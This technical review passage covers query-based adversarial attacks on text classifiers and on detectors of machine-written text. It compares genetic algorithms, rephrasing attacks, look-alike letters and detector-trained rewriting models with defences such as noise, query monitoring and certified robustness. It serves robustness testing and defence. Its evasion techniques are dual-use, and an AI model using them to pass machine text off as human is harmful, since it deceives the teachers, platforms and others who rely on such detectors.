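In a document with 50 sentences of 20 words, ranking every word takes 1,000 queries, while deleting each sentence and then each word in the most influential one takes 70. But *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* repeats this search for every replacement, so the method loses its advantage after about 14 replacements. On Yelp reviews, the method reduced the average number of queries for one BERT-like model only from 329 to 319.

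A tester could instead rank all the words in the ten most influential sentences at once. This takes 50 + 200 = 250 queries and yields 200 candidate words. A genetic algorithm could then mutate only those words, initially using about three generations of 20 members. This approach may miss sentences that have little influence individually but matter in combination.

Searching a text block by block keeps each search small. The Bayesian optimization method of Lee and colleagues divides a text into 40-word blocks and ranks them by deleting each one in turn, which takes 25 queries for 1,000 words. Each block then gets as many queries as it has substitutes. With five substitutes per word, that is at most 200 queries per block and 5,000 for one pass over the text. Reordering the blocks for later passes takes no further queries because the method uses what its statistical model has learned.

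The longest sequences Lee and colleagues tested were proteins, which averaged 411 symbols. Their attack changed the label of 99.8% of them with an average of 285 queries, while TextFooler managed 83.8% with 619. This is good evidence that the method can handle long sequences, but proteins use a small alphabet and have no grammar or style to preserve. Among their text datasets, IMDB had the longest documents. They also used one 641-word review, but only to measure computing time.

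A genetic algorithm can also edit one block of the text at a time. This concentrates its edits but doesn't reduce the number it needs, so a text that requires 50 changes still takes about 50 successive mutations.

Making several edits per mutation reduces the number of queries needed. With a population of 20 and five edits per mutation, a 1,000-word text reaches 50 changes after nine generations, or 764 queries, instead of 3,804. Each mutation compares four bundles of five edits instead of four single edits. A bundle is also more likely than a single edit to change a rounded score. But each bundle is scored as a whole, so edits that don't help are kept along with those that do, and the final text contains needless changes. Testing whether each original word can be restored adds at least one query per changed word, or 50 here.

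Label-only attacks such as LBA, the sampling attack of Guo and colleagues, edit the text at random until the label changes and then restore original words.

Rewriting phrases or sentences changes several words in one query. A genetic algorithm that rewrites one 20-word sentence per mutation could change 21 of the 50 sentences in a 1,000-word text within 20 generations. The model that writes each new version has more room to change the meaning, so people need to check these attacks more closely.

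### Tests on texts above 500 words

Przybyła and colleagues tested phrase-level rewriting on the credibility benchmark with only 50 queries per text and access to the classifier's score. Their attack, TREPAT, splits a text into fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. The attack then breaks the rephrasings into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and combines them with a beam search that keeps the five best versions. A simpler variant submits the rephrasings whole. The table shows success rates against BERT.

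| Texts | Average words | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random word order | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 24 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Twitter threads | 320 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it spent all 50 queries on ranking words. Editing words in random order instead raised its success rate to 11%. Whole rephrasings did best at every length, though on single sentences they left less than half of the characters unchanged.

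Two linguists compared a sample of TREPAT's texts with the best rival's. For news articles, when they preferred one version on meaning, they chose TREPAT's 75% of the time. The sample had only 44 articles, and the comparison doesn't show how many rewritten articles kept their meaning. TREPAT's advantage also depends on the tight query budget. At 250 queries, a beam search over single words overtook it on average across all tasks and classifiers.

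The comparison did not include a genetic algorithm. Przybyła and colleagues mention a 2024 shared task entry that combined a genetic algorithm with rephrasings from a language model, but they describe its results as unsatisfying.

Few other recent tests use texts this long. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests, the dataset with the longest texts averages 151 words per text, and in the 2025 comparison of block-deletion methods, the longest texts are from IMDB. There appears to be no published test of a genetic algorithm on texts above 500 words under a fixed query budget. Such a test would need word importance ranking and random order as baselines.

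## Testing detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text are typically run on essays and articles. A genetic algorithm searches against such a detector the same way it does against a sentiment classifier, but a success means something different.

### What counts as a wrong answer

Replacing a few words can change the correct label of a film review, which depends on what the review says, but not that of a machine-written essay, which depends on where the essay came from. Raters checked the labels of the edited film reviews by reading them, but they can't check an essay's origin that way, so a tester needs records of who or what wrote each text. Human readers still have to judge whether an edited text is fluent and says what it should.

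A text's origin is clear only when one person or one model wrote all of it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, point to in-between cases, such as a non-native speaker's draft that a language model rephrased. Most detector tests use texts that each come from a single source, so their error rates don't cover mixed writing.

Because operators often set high thresholds to avoid false accusations, researchers report the detection rate (the share of machine texts that the detector flags) at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts. Many also report the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

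AUROC and detection rate can move in opposite directions. Binoculars is a detector that compares the probabilities two language models assign to a text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, paraphrasing raised its AUROC from 85.4% to 93.5% but lowered its detection rate from 74% to 68%. The detection rate is the better measure of an attack because AUROC covers every threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be usable.

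Sentiment often depends on a few strong words, whereas a detector may add up weak evidence from the whole text. In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) estimated how much each token contributed to a detector's decision in 100 texts. They argue that word-level attacks work when a few tokens determine the decision. When the evidence is weak and spread across the text, most edits change tokens that hardly matter.

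### Evolutionary word substitution in 2023

*Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues to detectors. A language model proposes substitutes that fit each word's context. Each version in the starting population has several random replacements, and each generation combines the versions with the lowest detection scores.

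The search has a population of ten and uses 70 queries per text, enough to score the whole population seven times. It may change at most 20% of the words, not counting names and common function words, or about seven tokens per text. Members start with several edits, so the search doesn't have to build them up slowly, one per generation.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues also replaced random words under the same cap without querying the detector. They used 100 texts from each data set. Of the three target detectors, DetectGPT is a likelihood detector and the other two are classifiers.

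| Detector | Machine texts | Measure | Before | Random words | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | GPT-2 XL, news | AUROC | 84.4% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| DetectGPT | ChatGPT, news | AUROC | 56.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI's classifier of 2023 | ChatGPT, news | Detection rate | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| OpenAI's classifier of 2023 | ChatGPT, answers to questions | Detection rate | 54% | 2% | 0% |
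| RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 | Attack success rate | – | 2% | 68% |

The search was hardly necessary against DetectGPT and OpenAI's classifier. Random replacements already pushed DetectGPT's AUROC below 50%, so it usually scored the edited machine texts as more human than the human ones. On ChatGPT texts, DetectGPT was barely better than guessing before any attack. At its own threshold, OpenAI's classifier missed about half or more of the unedited machine texts, and after random replacement it caught only 2%. The search still lowered the classifier's AUROC on news, from 69.9% after random replacement to 43.4%, which would matter to an operator who chose a lower threshold.

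Only RoBERTa-Large, a classifier that its developers trained on GPT-2 texts, withstood random replacement. Even there, as in the 2018 experiment on film reviews, the baseline had far fewer attempts: one per text, against 70 queries for the search. If every random version had an independent 2% chance of passing, the best of 70 would pass 76% of the time:

1 − 0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.76

The real figure would be lower, since some texts are harder than others, but Shi and colleagues didn't run this baseline.

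The only attack tested on watermarks used no queries and replaced the words that were hardest for a language model to predict. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, this lowered the detection rate from 96% to 35% in one setting and from 95% to 61% in another. The texts had only 100 tokens, which makes a watermark easier to remove.

Three crowdworkers rated the quality of 20 texts per method from 1 to 3. For news texts edited against OpenAI's classifier, the evolutionary search lowered average fluency from 2.79 to 2.49 and plausibility from 2.76 to 2.68. Against DetectGPT, fluency fell to 2.35 and plausibility to 2.40. The ratings don't cover the texts that evaded RoBERTa-Large, the one detector that random replacement couldn't evade.

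Plausibility here means that a text is a reasonable response to its prompt, so it can score well even after its facts change. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples of the watermark attack, a news report on breast cancer became a report on bone cancer.

### When no single replacement helps

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, October 2026) reports a word-level search against a RoBERTa classifier trained on data from M4, a collection of human and machine texts. BERT proposed substitutes, and a greedy search kept whichever lowered the detector's score most. On 49 of 50 texts, no substitution lowered the score enough to be worth making. Creanga and Dinu conclude that the evidence is spread across the whole text, since the search should have found any giveaway words.

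Other results suggest that trained classifiers resist simple word swaps better than likelihood statistics. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms, without querying the detector, cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, while two trained classifiers lost less than three points of AUROC. A synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces, so each swap directly shifts a likelihood statistic.

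If the evidence really is spread throughout the text, a genetic algorithm faces the same obstacle as greedy search. For example, a 200-word text with a score of 0.9999, the RoBERTa detector's average on one set of machine texts, has a logit of 9.2. If every word contributes equally, each adds 0.046 to the logit, and removing one word's contribution lowers the score by about 0.000005.

A 20% cap allows at most 40 words to be replaced. Removing the contributions of 40 words lowers the logit to 7.4 and the score to 0.9994. To reach a score of 0.5, each replacement would have to lower the logit by 0.23, five times an average word's contribution. Crossover can combine such replacements but can't create them, so every word-level search fails if the list of substitutes doesn't contain them.

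Saturation could produce the same result even if good substitutes exist. Ten swaps that each lower the logit by a full point would change the label, but the first would lower the score by only 0.0002, and a greedy search that requires a larger gain would reject it. Creanga and Dinu don't say how large a gain they required. A genetic algorithm that starts with several edits per member, as Shi and colleagues' does, could avoid this problem. Testers who own the detector can tell which explanation applies by repeating the search on the logits.

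Word-level searches sometimes succeed against RoBERTa detectors. Gu and colleagues ran TextFooler against RoBERTa classifiers for six kinds of text. It succeeded on 7% of science and technology texts, 59% of creative writing and 26% on average. The detectors tested by Gu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Creanga and Dinu differ in their training data and in the models that wrote the machine texts. The searches also drew on different substitutes, so comparing their results can't show how much using a population helps.

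The small sample is only a minor limitation of the 2026 result. With 49 failures in 50 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 89% to nearly 100%, so a worthwhile swap might exist for as many as one text in ten. A larger sample from the same setup would narrow that range but wouldn't show what happens with another detector, another list of substitutes or a search that tries several swaps at once.

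The detector's calibration is a bigger problem. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 76.3% of formal human texts, and a detector that flags most texts is hard to evade even if it cannot tell human writing from machine writing. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false alarms but cut the detection rate to 1.2%. Creanga and Dinu found no single threshold that worked well.

Yet they report an AUROC of 1.000 for each of five kinds of text, which implies that some threshold separates human from machine texts almost perfectly within each kind. The figures may come from different samples, or the right threshold may vary widely between kinds of text. If the threshold were close to 1, a much smaller fall in score would count as evasion, so the word-swap test would need to be repeated at that threshold.

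The same detector was much weaker when letters were replaced with look-alikes from other alphabets, which got 41% of machine texts past it. Converting those letters back before detection reduced this to 2%.

### Spending queries once instead of on every text

Genetic algorithms, greedy search and word importance ranking all start over with each text. Some recent attacks instead train a rewriting model against the detector once, then rewrite any number of texts without further queries. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 queries in total, while TextFooler needed 500 to 700 per text in the paper's experiments. Gu and colleagues report 2,914 queries per text for TextFooler, 18,827 for the character-editing attack Charmer, and none for their own method after training.

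The next table shows the total number of queries for different numbers of texts, using 600 queries per text for Meng and colleagues' TextFooler runs. The figure for MASH is a lower limit, based on its training set of about 6,000 pairs, in which the detector must score both texts of each pair.

| Method | 10 texts | 100 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, Shi and colleagues | 700 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
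| TextFooler, Meng and colleagues' count | 6,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| TextFooler, Gu and colleagues' count | 29,140 | 291,400 | 2.9 million |
| GradEscape | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| MASH | 12,000 or more | 12,000 or more | 12,000 or more |

The 2023 evolutionary search uses fewer queries in total than GradEscape for up to 28 texts, and fewer than MASH up to at least 171 texts. TextFooler has used more queries than GradEscape by the fourth text, even on the lower count. These totals don't account for differences in success rate or in how much the text changes. The count for MASH also leaves out an optional final step that improves the wording and queries the detector again for each text.

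MASH evaded the RoBERTa detectors on about 90% of texts on average, with a range of 73% to 100% depending on the kind of text. Meng and colleagues report that GradEscape was about 90% as effective with 2,000 queries as with full access to the detector. In Gu and colleagues' tests, however, GradEscape evaded the RoBERTa detectors on only 25% of texts on average. They trained it against their own substitute detectors, which may explain part of the gap. As with the label-only attacks, results for the same method vary widely depending on which group tests it.

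An attacker may have to train a new rewriting model for each kind of text or each detector. When Meng and colleagues trained the model entirely on one kind of text and used it on another, its evasion rate dropped sharply. Gu and colleagues found that success fell almost to zero for some combinations of training and test texts that included Reuters news.

A per-text query budget does not account for this kind of attack. A tester who allows 1,000 queries for each of 100 texts permits 100,000 in total, several times what either rewriting model needs for training. Testers should therefore report the total number of queries, the number of texts, and the cap per text.

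A cap on queries may not protect a detector if its training data are public. Meng and colleagues used texts from the same source as a detector's training set and, without querying the detector, nearly matched the results obtained with full access to it.

### How accurate current detectors are

The open-source detectors in most attack papers are much weaker than the best commercial ones. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from six genres, including news, novels and product reviews. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote matching passages. They tested three commercial detectors and an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

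At a threshold of 0.5, the commercial detectors flagged 0% to 0.7% of the human passages. Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine passages, depending on the model that wrote them, and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%. Originality.ai's miss rate ranged from 2.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 37% for Claude Opus 4.

The RoBERTa classifier flagged 95% of the human passages, and its AUROC ranged from 40% to 78%, often close to chance. It belongs to the same family as the detector that Shi and colleagues' search evaded 68% of the time. A high evasion rate against such a detector is therefore weak evidence about current ones, and an operator who relied on it would have a serious false-positive problem even without an attack.

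Jabarian and Imas also propose comparing detectors by capping the false alarm rate and then counting the misses. At the strictest cap, 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the texts from most models. But the sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test a cap that strict. A single false alarm would be a rate of 0.05%, and even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

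In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, which 99 authors had published before ChatGPT existed. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote two passages per author, one from a short prompt and one imitating the author's style based on five samples. This gave 297 machine passages of each type.

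| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine passages missed | Style imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

On average, the detectors missed 13% of the imitations, although the models never queried a detector. Any query-based attack should therefore have to beat a no-query baseline. The 13% depends partly on Epoch AI's choice to count a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss. If "Mixed" counted as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on the imitations would fall from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

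Most of Originality.ai's false alarms came from fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human passages. Less established detectors can do far worse. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test on ten articles from 2020 to 2022, all of which one detector rated as mostly machine-written.

Detector results also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 in June 2026, and Clubic's *Comment les détecteurs d'IA devinent-ils qu'un texte vient de ChatGPT ?* already describes Pangram 4. Reports of an attack's success rate should include the detector's version and the test date.

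A detector's measured accuracy can depend more on the choice of machine texts than on the attack. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Binoculars' AUROC was 100% on ChatGPT texts but 43% on texts from MPT, an older open-weight model. The most damaging attack on Binoculars lowered its AUROC by 18 points, about a third of that gap.

### Testing human-written texts too

Most robustness tests edit only the machine texts and compare them with untouched human writing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* argues that these tests miss false accusations against people who run their own writing through grammar correction and formatting tools. The study applied the same edits to both kinds of text and tested nine detectors on two collections. It set each threshold so that 1% of one half of the unedited human texts exceeded it, and measured the results on the other half.

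Invisible characters most clearly show the difference between editing only the machine texts and editing the human texts too. When only the machine texts contained them, the AUROC of a simple likelihood detector rose from 75% to nearly 100%. When the human texts contained them too, the AUROC was 58%, and the detector flagged 98% of the edited human texts. Across both collections, 39 combinations of detector and edit seemed to improve the AUROC, but none of these gains remained significant when the human texts got the same edits.

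For synonym substitution, the extra test is mostly reassuring about false alarms. The edits also moved human texts toward the human side, and no likelihood detector flagged more than 0.3% of them. Binoculars' AUROC fell from 85% to 67% when only the machine texts were edited, but only to 80% when both kinds were. Its detection rate at the fixed threshold was 30% in both cases, because editing human texts changes neither the threshold nor the machine texts' scores.

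Running a genetic algorithm's evasion search on human texts doesn't measure false accusations, because the algorithm queries the detector to pick edits that make the texts look more human. A tester can instead apply random replacements from the same list of substitutes to human texts and count how many become flagged as machine-written. Running the search toward a machine-written label would show how few edits it takes to get a human text flagged within the same query budget.

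## Defending a classifier and judging a robustness report

A genetic algorithm needs scores that respond to its edits, reliable answers and enough queries to finish. The operator of a classifier can take any of these away without changing the classifier's weights. Retraining the classifier so that fewer adversarial examples exist is a different kind of defence, and a failed attack is weak evidence that it worked.

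### Hiding or distorting the scores

Returning only labels removes the fitness signal, while rounding the scores removes it only when the classifier is very confident. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, the classifier rated a film review negative with 78.0% confidence. At that confidence, scores rounded to two decimals still show the effect of most useful edits.

Attackers can respond to hidden scores with label-only search. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, this method succeeded on 98.9% of IMDB reviews against BERT, compared with 98.7% for particle swarm with full access to the scores, but the label-only search had no query cap. Under the tight caps that Guo and colleagues set, hiding the scores mostly made the attacker's texts worse. Hiding scores also hurts honest users, who need a detector's score to choose their own threshold.

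Operators can also return misleading scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) alters an image classifier's probabilities to point attackers in the wrong direction, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change to the probabilities. Its analysis predicts that a search keeping only edits that improve the score will accept bad edits and reject good ones. A genetic algorithm's mutation step makes this kind of choice. The paper tests the method only on images, though, and because the top label never changes, an attacker can ignore the scores and run a label-only search.

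### Adding noise

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvFooler, a defence for text that adds a little random noise at every layer of the network. The same text then gets a slightly different score on each query, so a search that deletes words to see which ones matter gets a partly random ranking. The table shows the paper's results for BERT on IMDB, where TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words.

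| Defence | Accuracy on unedited texts | Accuracy after TextFooler | Average queries | Time to classify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 11.9% | 439 | 75 s |
| FreeLB (adversarial training) | 92.3% | 28.9% | 670 | 75 s |
| RanMASK (randomized smoothing) | 92.6% | 35.8% | 2,392 | 1,752 s |
| AdvFooler (noise) | 91.9% | 49.1% | 2,759 | 77 s |
| SAFER (randomized smoothing) | 92.1% | 50.5% | 1,262 | 1,772 s |

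AdvFooler needs no retraining and adds almost no running time. On AG News its gain was smaller, from 36.8% to 50.1%.

An attacker can submit each text several times and average the scores. Hoang and colleagues concede that this would roughly recover the original importance scores, but they did not test it. Suppose two substitutes differ by 0.02 in their true effect and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. With one reading each, the search picks the worse substitute 24% of the time. With four readings each, the error falls to 8%, and with nine to 2%. But nine readings per text limit a budget of 1,000 queries to 111 different texts, so a tester should report how well the attack does when it averages repeated readings within the same budget.

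Noisy scores are a particular problem for a genetic algorithm that stores them, because elitism can copy a mediocre version of the text into every later generation after one lucky score.

The defence's noise can also produce false successes. If each edited text has a 5% chance of being mislabelled on any one query, a search that submits 100 such texts will almost certainly see at least one flip. In a label-only test, Hoang and colleagues dealt with this by submitting each apparent success five more times and taking the most common label. A text with a 5% chance of flipping would pass that check about once in 900 tries. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 58.3% without the defence and between 78.8% and 85.7% with it, depending on the amount of noise. But the 2020 label-only attack left BERT with at most 8% accuracy on any of its test sets. The attack in this test was much weaker, so the result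 is weaker evidence that the defence works.

### Limiting and watching the queries

A rate limit slows a search but doesn't stop an attacker who can wait. Operators can also look for search patterns in their logs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this for image classifiers, on the grounds that black-box attacks send long runs of very similar queries. The defence stores a summary of every query and compares each new query with the stored summaries. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the operator can reject the query or ban the account.

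*Blacklight* (2020) points out that the first detector cleared its memory after each query it caught, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could carry on. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers then adapted by choosing edits just large enough to keep successive queries below the similarity threshold, and that comparing single queries can also flag harmless users. It proposes judging a user's whole query history instead.

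Similar queries are easy to spot in text, since two versions of a 200-word review with ten edits each still share at least 180 words. But a writer who corrects a few sentences and checks the essay again also submits near-copies, so a detector's honest users look much more like attackers than an image classifier's do. A low similarity threshold would flag writers who revise their work. A check for near-copies would probably miss attacks that rewrite whole sentences, because their queries share less text, and the rewriting models described in the previous section, because they learn from many unrelated texts.

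Some attacks never query the target and instead reuse texts that fooled another model. The 2020 label-only experiments tested this by giving InferSent, a classifier of sentence pairs, the adversarial texts made against BERT. InferSent classified 84.0% of the original SNLI pairs correctly, but only 38.5% of the texts that had fooled BERT. The attack transferred poorly on IMDB, where an LSTM correctly classified 86.9% of the adversarial reviews made against BERT, compared with 89.8% of the originals. A query limit therefore protects a classifier of long reviews better than one of short sentences.

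### Training and cleaning

The defences so far make the classifier's mistakes harder to find without removing them. Adversarial training is meant to remove them by adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data.

In the first attempt at adversarial training, Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial reviews, added them to the 25,000 in the IMDB training set and trained a new model from scratch. It classified nearly all the added examples correctly but resisted the attack on new reviews no better than before. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* retrained BERT on the IMDB and SNLI training sets plus adversarial examples made from 10% of each. Accuracy after the attack rose by 15%, and the share of words the attack changed rose by 10%. If these are percentage points, BERT's accuracy on IMDB went from 1% to about 16%, so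 the attack still succeeded on most reviews. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so we can't tell whether the larger share of adversarial examples explains the better result.

Newer methods, such as FreeLB in the table above, alter word vectors instead of words during training. FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler's attack from 11.9% to 28.9% without increasing running time. Hoang and colleagues found that combining it with AdvFooler raised accuracy to 50.3%, barely more than AdvFooler's noise achieved alone.

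Operators can also remove whole types of edit by cleaning the text before classifying it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested detectors with software that deletes invisible characters, collapses repeated spaces and turns look-alike letters from other alphabets back into Latin ones. In one likelihood detector, cleaning cut the false alarms caused by invisible characters from 98.5% to 1.0%. A hand-picked list of 47 look-alike pairs raised false accusations for none of the nine detectors, but a much longer official table raised them for four. Cleaning can't undo synonym swaps, because nothing in the text shows which word the writer originally used.

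### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no combination of allowed edits can change the label of a given text. Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to produce the first certificates for word substitution. For each word, they take the vectors of all its permitted substitutes and record the lowest and highest value of every coordinate. From these ranges, they compute lower and upper bounds on each later value in the network.

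Suppose one step of the network computes 2a − b, and across a word's possible substitutes a ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 and b from 0.2 to 0.5. The result must lie between 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3 and 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. Carrying these bounds through to the last layer gives the worst possible score for the true label. If the classifier still predicts the true label at that score, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction. This avoids testing each version of the text separately, and the median IMDB review in this search space has about 10^31 versions.

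The bounds are cautious. Possibly no substitute has both a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, and this slack accumulates from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the bounds tight, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

with κ rising gradually during training. The table gives results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. "Data augmentation" means training on four randomly edited copies of each review.

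| Training | Accuracy after the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same idea to character edits as well as synonyms.

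*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds widen exponentially with the depth of the network and give no usable result for BERT. Most work that followed interval bounds uses randomized smoothing, which treats the classifier as a black box. It classifies many randomly edited copies of the text and returns the most common label. *SAFER* (2020) makes the copies by replacing words with random choices from a fixed list for each word.

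The proof depends on how much the copies overlap, which is easiest to see with random deletion. Suppose each copy keeps a random tenth of the words. If an attacker replaces two words, a copy loses both with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which leaves it the same as it would have been without the attack. At most 19% of the votes can therefore change. With two labels, a text whose label wins more than 69% of the votes is safe against any two replacements. Certifying against five replacements requires a vote above 91%, and seven can't be certified even when the vote is unanimous. The classifier must also be accurate when it sees only a tenth of the words. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses random deletion to certify against inserted and deleted words as well as replaced ones. Because the program estimates the votes from a sample, the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

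Certified accuracy has risen slowly. The 2022 causal-intervention method reached 76.45% on IMDB, about two points above the 2019 figure, and 90.58% on Yelp. *Text-CRS* (2023) makes closer synonyms more likely to appear in the random copies, and *CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing to large language models. The loss in ordinary accuracy varies. In the 2022 comparison, SAFER gained some robustness only when its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%, but Hoang and colleagues measured almost no loss on IMDB. Running time is a more consistent problem, since both smoothing methods in their table took over 20 times as long as the plain classifier.

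An attacker can respond to a certificate by using an edit it doesn't cover, such as a typo, an unlisted word or a rewritten sentence. The list of substitutes also has to be sound. Jia and colleagues considered making their model treat neighbouring words as identical, but following the chains of neighbours would have merged 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

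### Detectors that adapt after release

Once developers release a detector of machine-written text, anyone who can query it can adjust their text to that version. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) proposes test-time adaptation, in which the detector keeps learning from the unlabelled texts that people submit.

The main version of this method starts with known human texts and a new batch that mixes human and machine writing. It looks for a classifier that accepts all the known human texts and flags as many of the new ones as possible. Human texts in the batch resemble the known ones, so they mostly pass. Machine texts resemble one another, so the classifier can learn the features shared by texts with a new disguise, even though no single text would reveal them.

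To test the adaptive detector, an AI agent repeatedly revised a prompt for rewriting scientific abstracts until the rewritten text evaded a given detector. Pangram caught 96% of ordinary machine text but 27.0% of the disguised text, while the adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text. The researchers then ran three rounds, retraining an ordinary classifier before each one on labelled examples of all the earlier disguises. In the last round, that classifier caught 49.2% and the adaptive detector caught 99%.

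The detectors reached these detection rates at different false alarm rates. The paper also gives balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of human text that passes. Pangram's balanced accuracy of 63.5% implies that it flagged essentially no human text. The adaptive detector's 94.4% in the last round implies that it flagged about 10% of human text, far too much for accusing individual students. The adaptive detector also had the harder task of judging single sentences, while Pangram read whole abstracts. Comparing the two at a 1% false alarm rate would show how much of the adaptive detector's advantage remains.

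The method also needs a batch of texts, so a teacher with one suspicious essay can't use it the way a company that receives thousands of texts a day can. It depends on the disguised texts resembling one another, as they naturally do when they all come from one prompt. A genetic algorithm edits each text separately, guided by that text's own scores, and no one has tested whether the results have enough in common for the detector to learn from them.

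Adapting a classifier can also help prevent false accusations as human writing changes. An ordinary classifier that the researchers trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A version that learned from known machine text and unlabelled new text stayed near 90%, although it was worse at catching machine text. Verified human writing from recent years is scarce, and human and machine styles may converge. "It isn't entirely clear if this will be a solvable problem," Raghavan told Zewe of MIT News.

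### What a failed genetic attack shows

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a genetic algorithm tries only a few thousand versions of a text out of perhaps 10^31. Accuracy after the attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. For the network that Jia and colleagues trained with data augmentation, the true figure lies between 0.3% and 35.2%. For the one they trained with interval bounds, it lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. The attack's result is a close estimate of true robustness only for the second network.

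A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's quality, such as saturated scores, a text too long for the number of generations, or constraints that reject nearly every candidate. A defence that works by hiding the scores or adding noise leaves the adversarial examples in place. A tester can check for this by attacking the model again with the defence switched off and counting how many of the resulting texts also fool the defended model. If most do, the defence has only made the search harder.

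### A checklist for a robustness report

1. Access: find out whether the target returned full scores, rounded scores or labels, and whether any method in the comparison used gradients.
2. Budget: look for the cap per text, and check that the count includes setup, failed runs, repeat submissions to a noisy model and any training of a rewriting model.
3. Search space: check that every search had the same substitutes and constraints.
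4. Random seeds: a genetic algorithm gives a different result on each run, so the report should give the average and the spread over several runs.
5. Baseline: word importance ranking and random replacement should have the same budget, with restarts if they finish early.
6. Text length: look for the average length, any truncation and the number of generations. Length affects false alarms too. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the detector RADAR seemed to improve from catching 24% of machine texts to 74% when the texts were cut to 50 words, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length.
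7. Validity: check that people labelled a random sample of the successful texts, following the blind procedure described earlier.

A report on a detector should also give the threshold, the false alarm rate on separate human-written texts, and the version and date. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram classified only 34.0% of the model's abstracts as machine-written or machine-assisted. An update in May improved this greatly, so a test from April would have been out of date within weeks.

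### One result, counted five ways

An invented report has the headline that a genetic attack "fools a sentiment classifier on 80% of reviews with an average of 300 queries". Its appendix gives the details. The tester took 200 reviews, of which the classifier labelled 180 correctly. For 30 of these, the scores stayed at 1.00, the program stopped after 200 queries, and the tester dropped them as "not attackable". Of the other 150, the attack succeeded on 120 and failed on 30 after 1,000 queries each. The average of 300 covers only the successes, and neither it nor the 1,000 includes the 80 queries that each of the 150 runs used to build its starting population. Readers checked 50 of the successful texts and found that 40 had kept their original sentiment.

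| What the count includes | Successes | Success rate | Total queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the headline | 120 of 150 | 80% | 36,000 | 300 |
| Plus setup for successful runs | 120 of 150 | 80% | 45,600 | 380 |
| Plus failed runs | 120 of 150 | 80% | 78,000 | 650 |
| Plus the dropped reviews | 120 of 180 | 67% | 84,000 | 700 |
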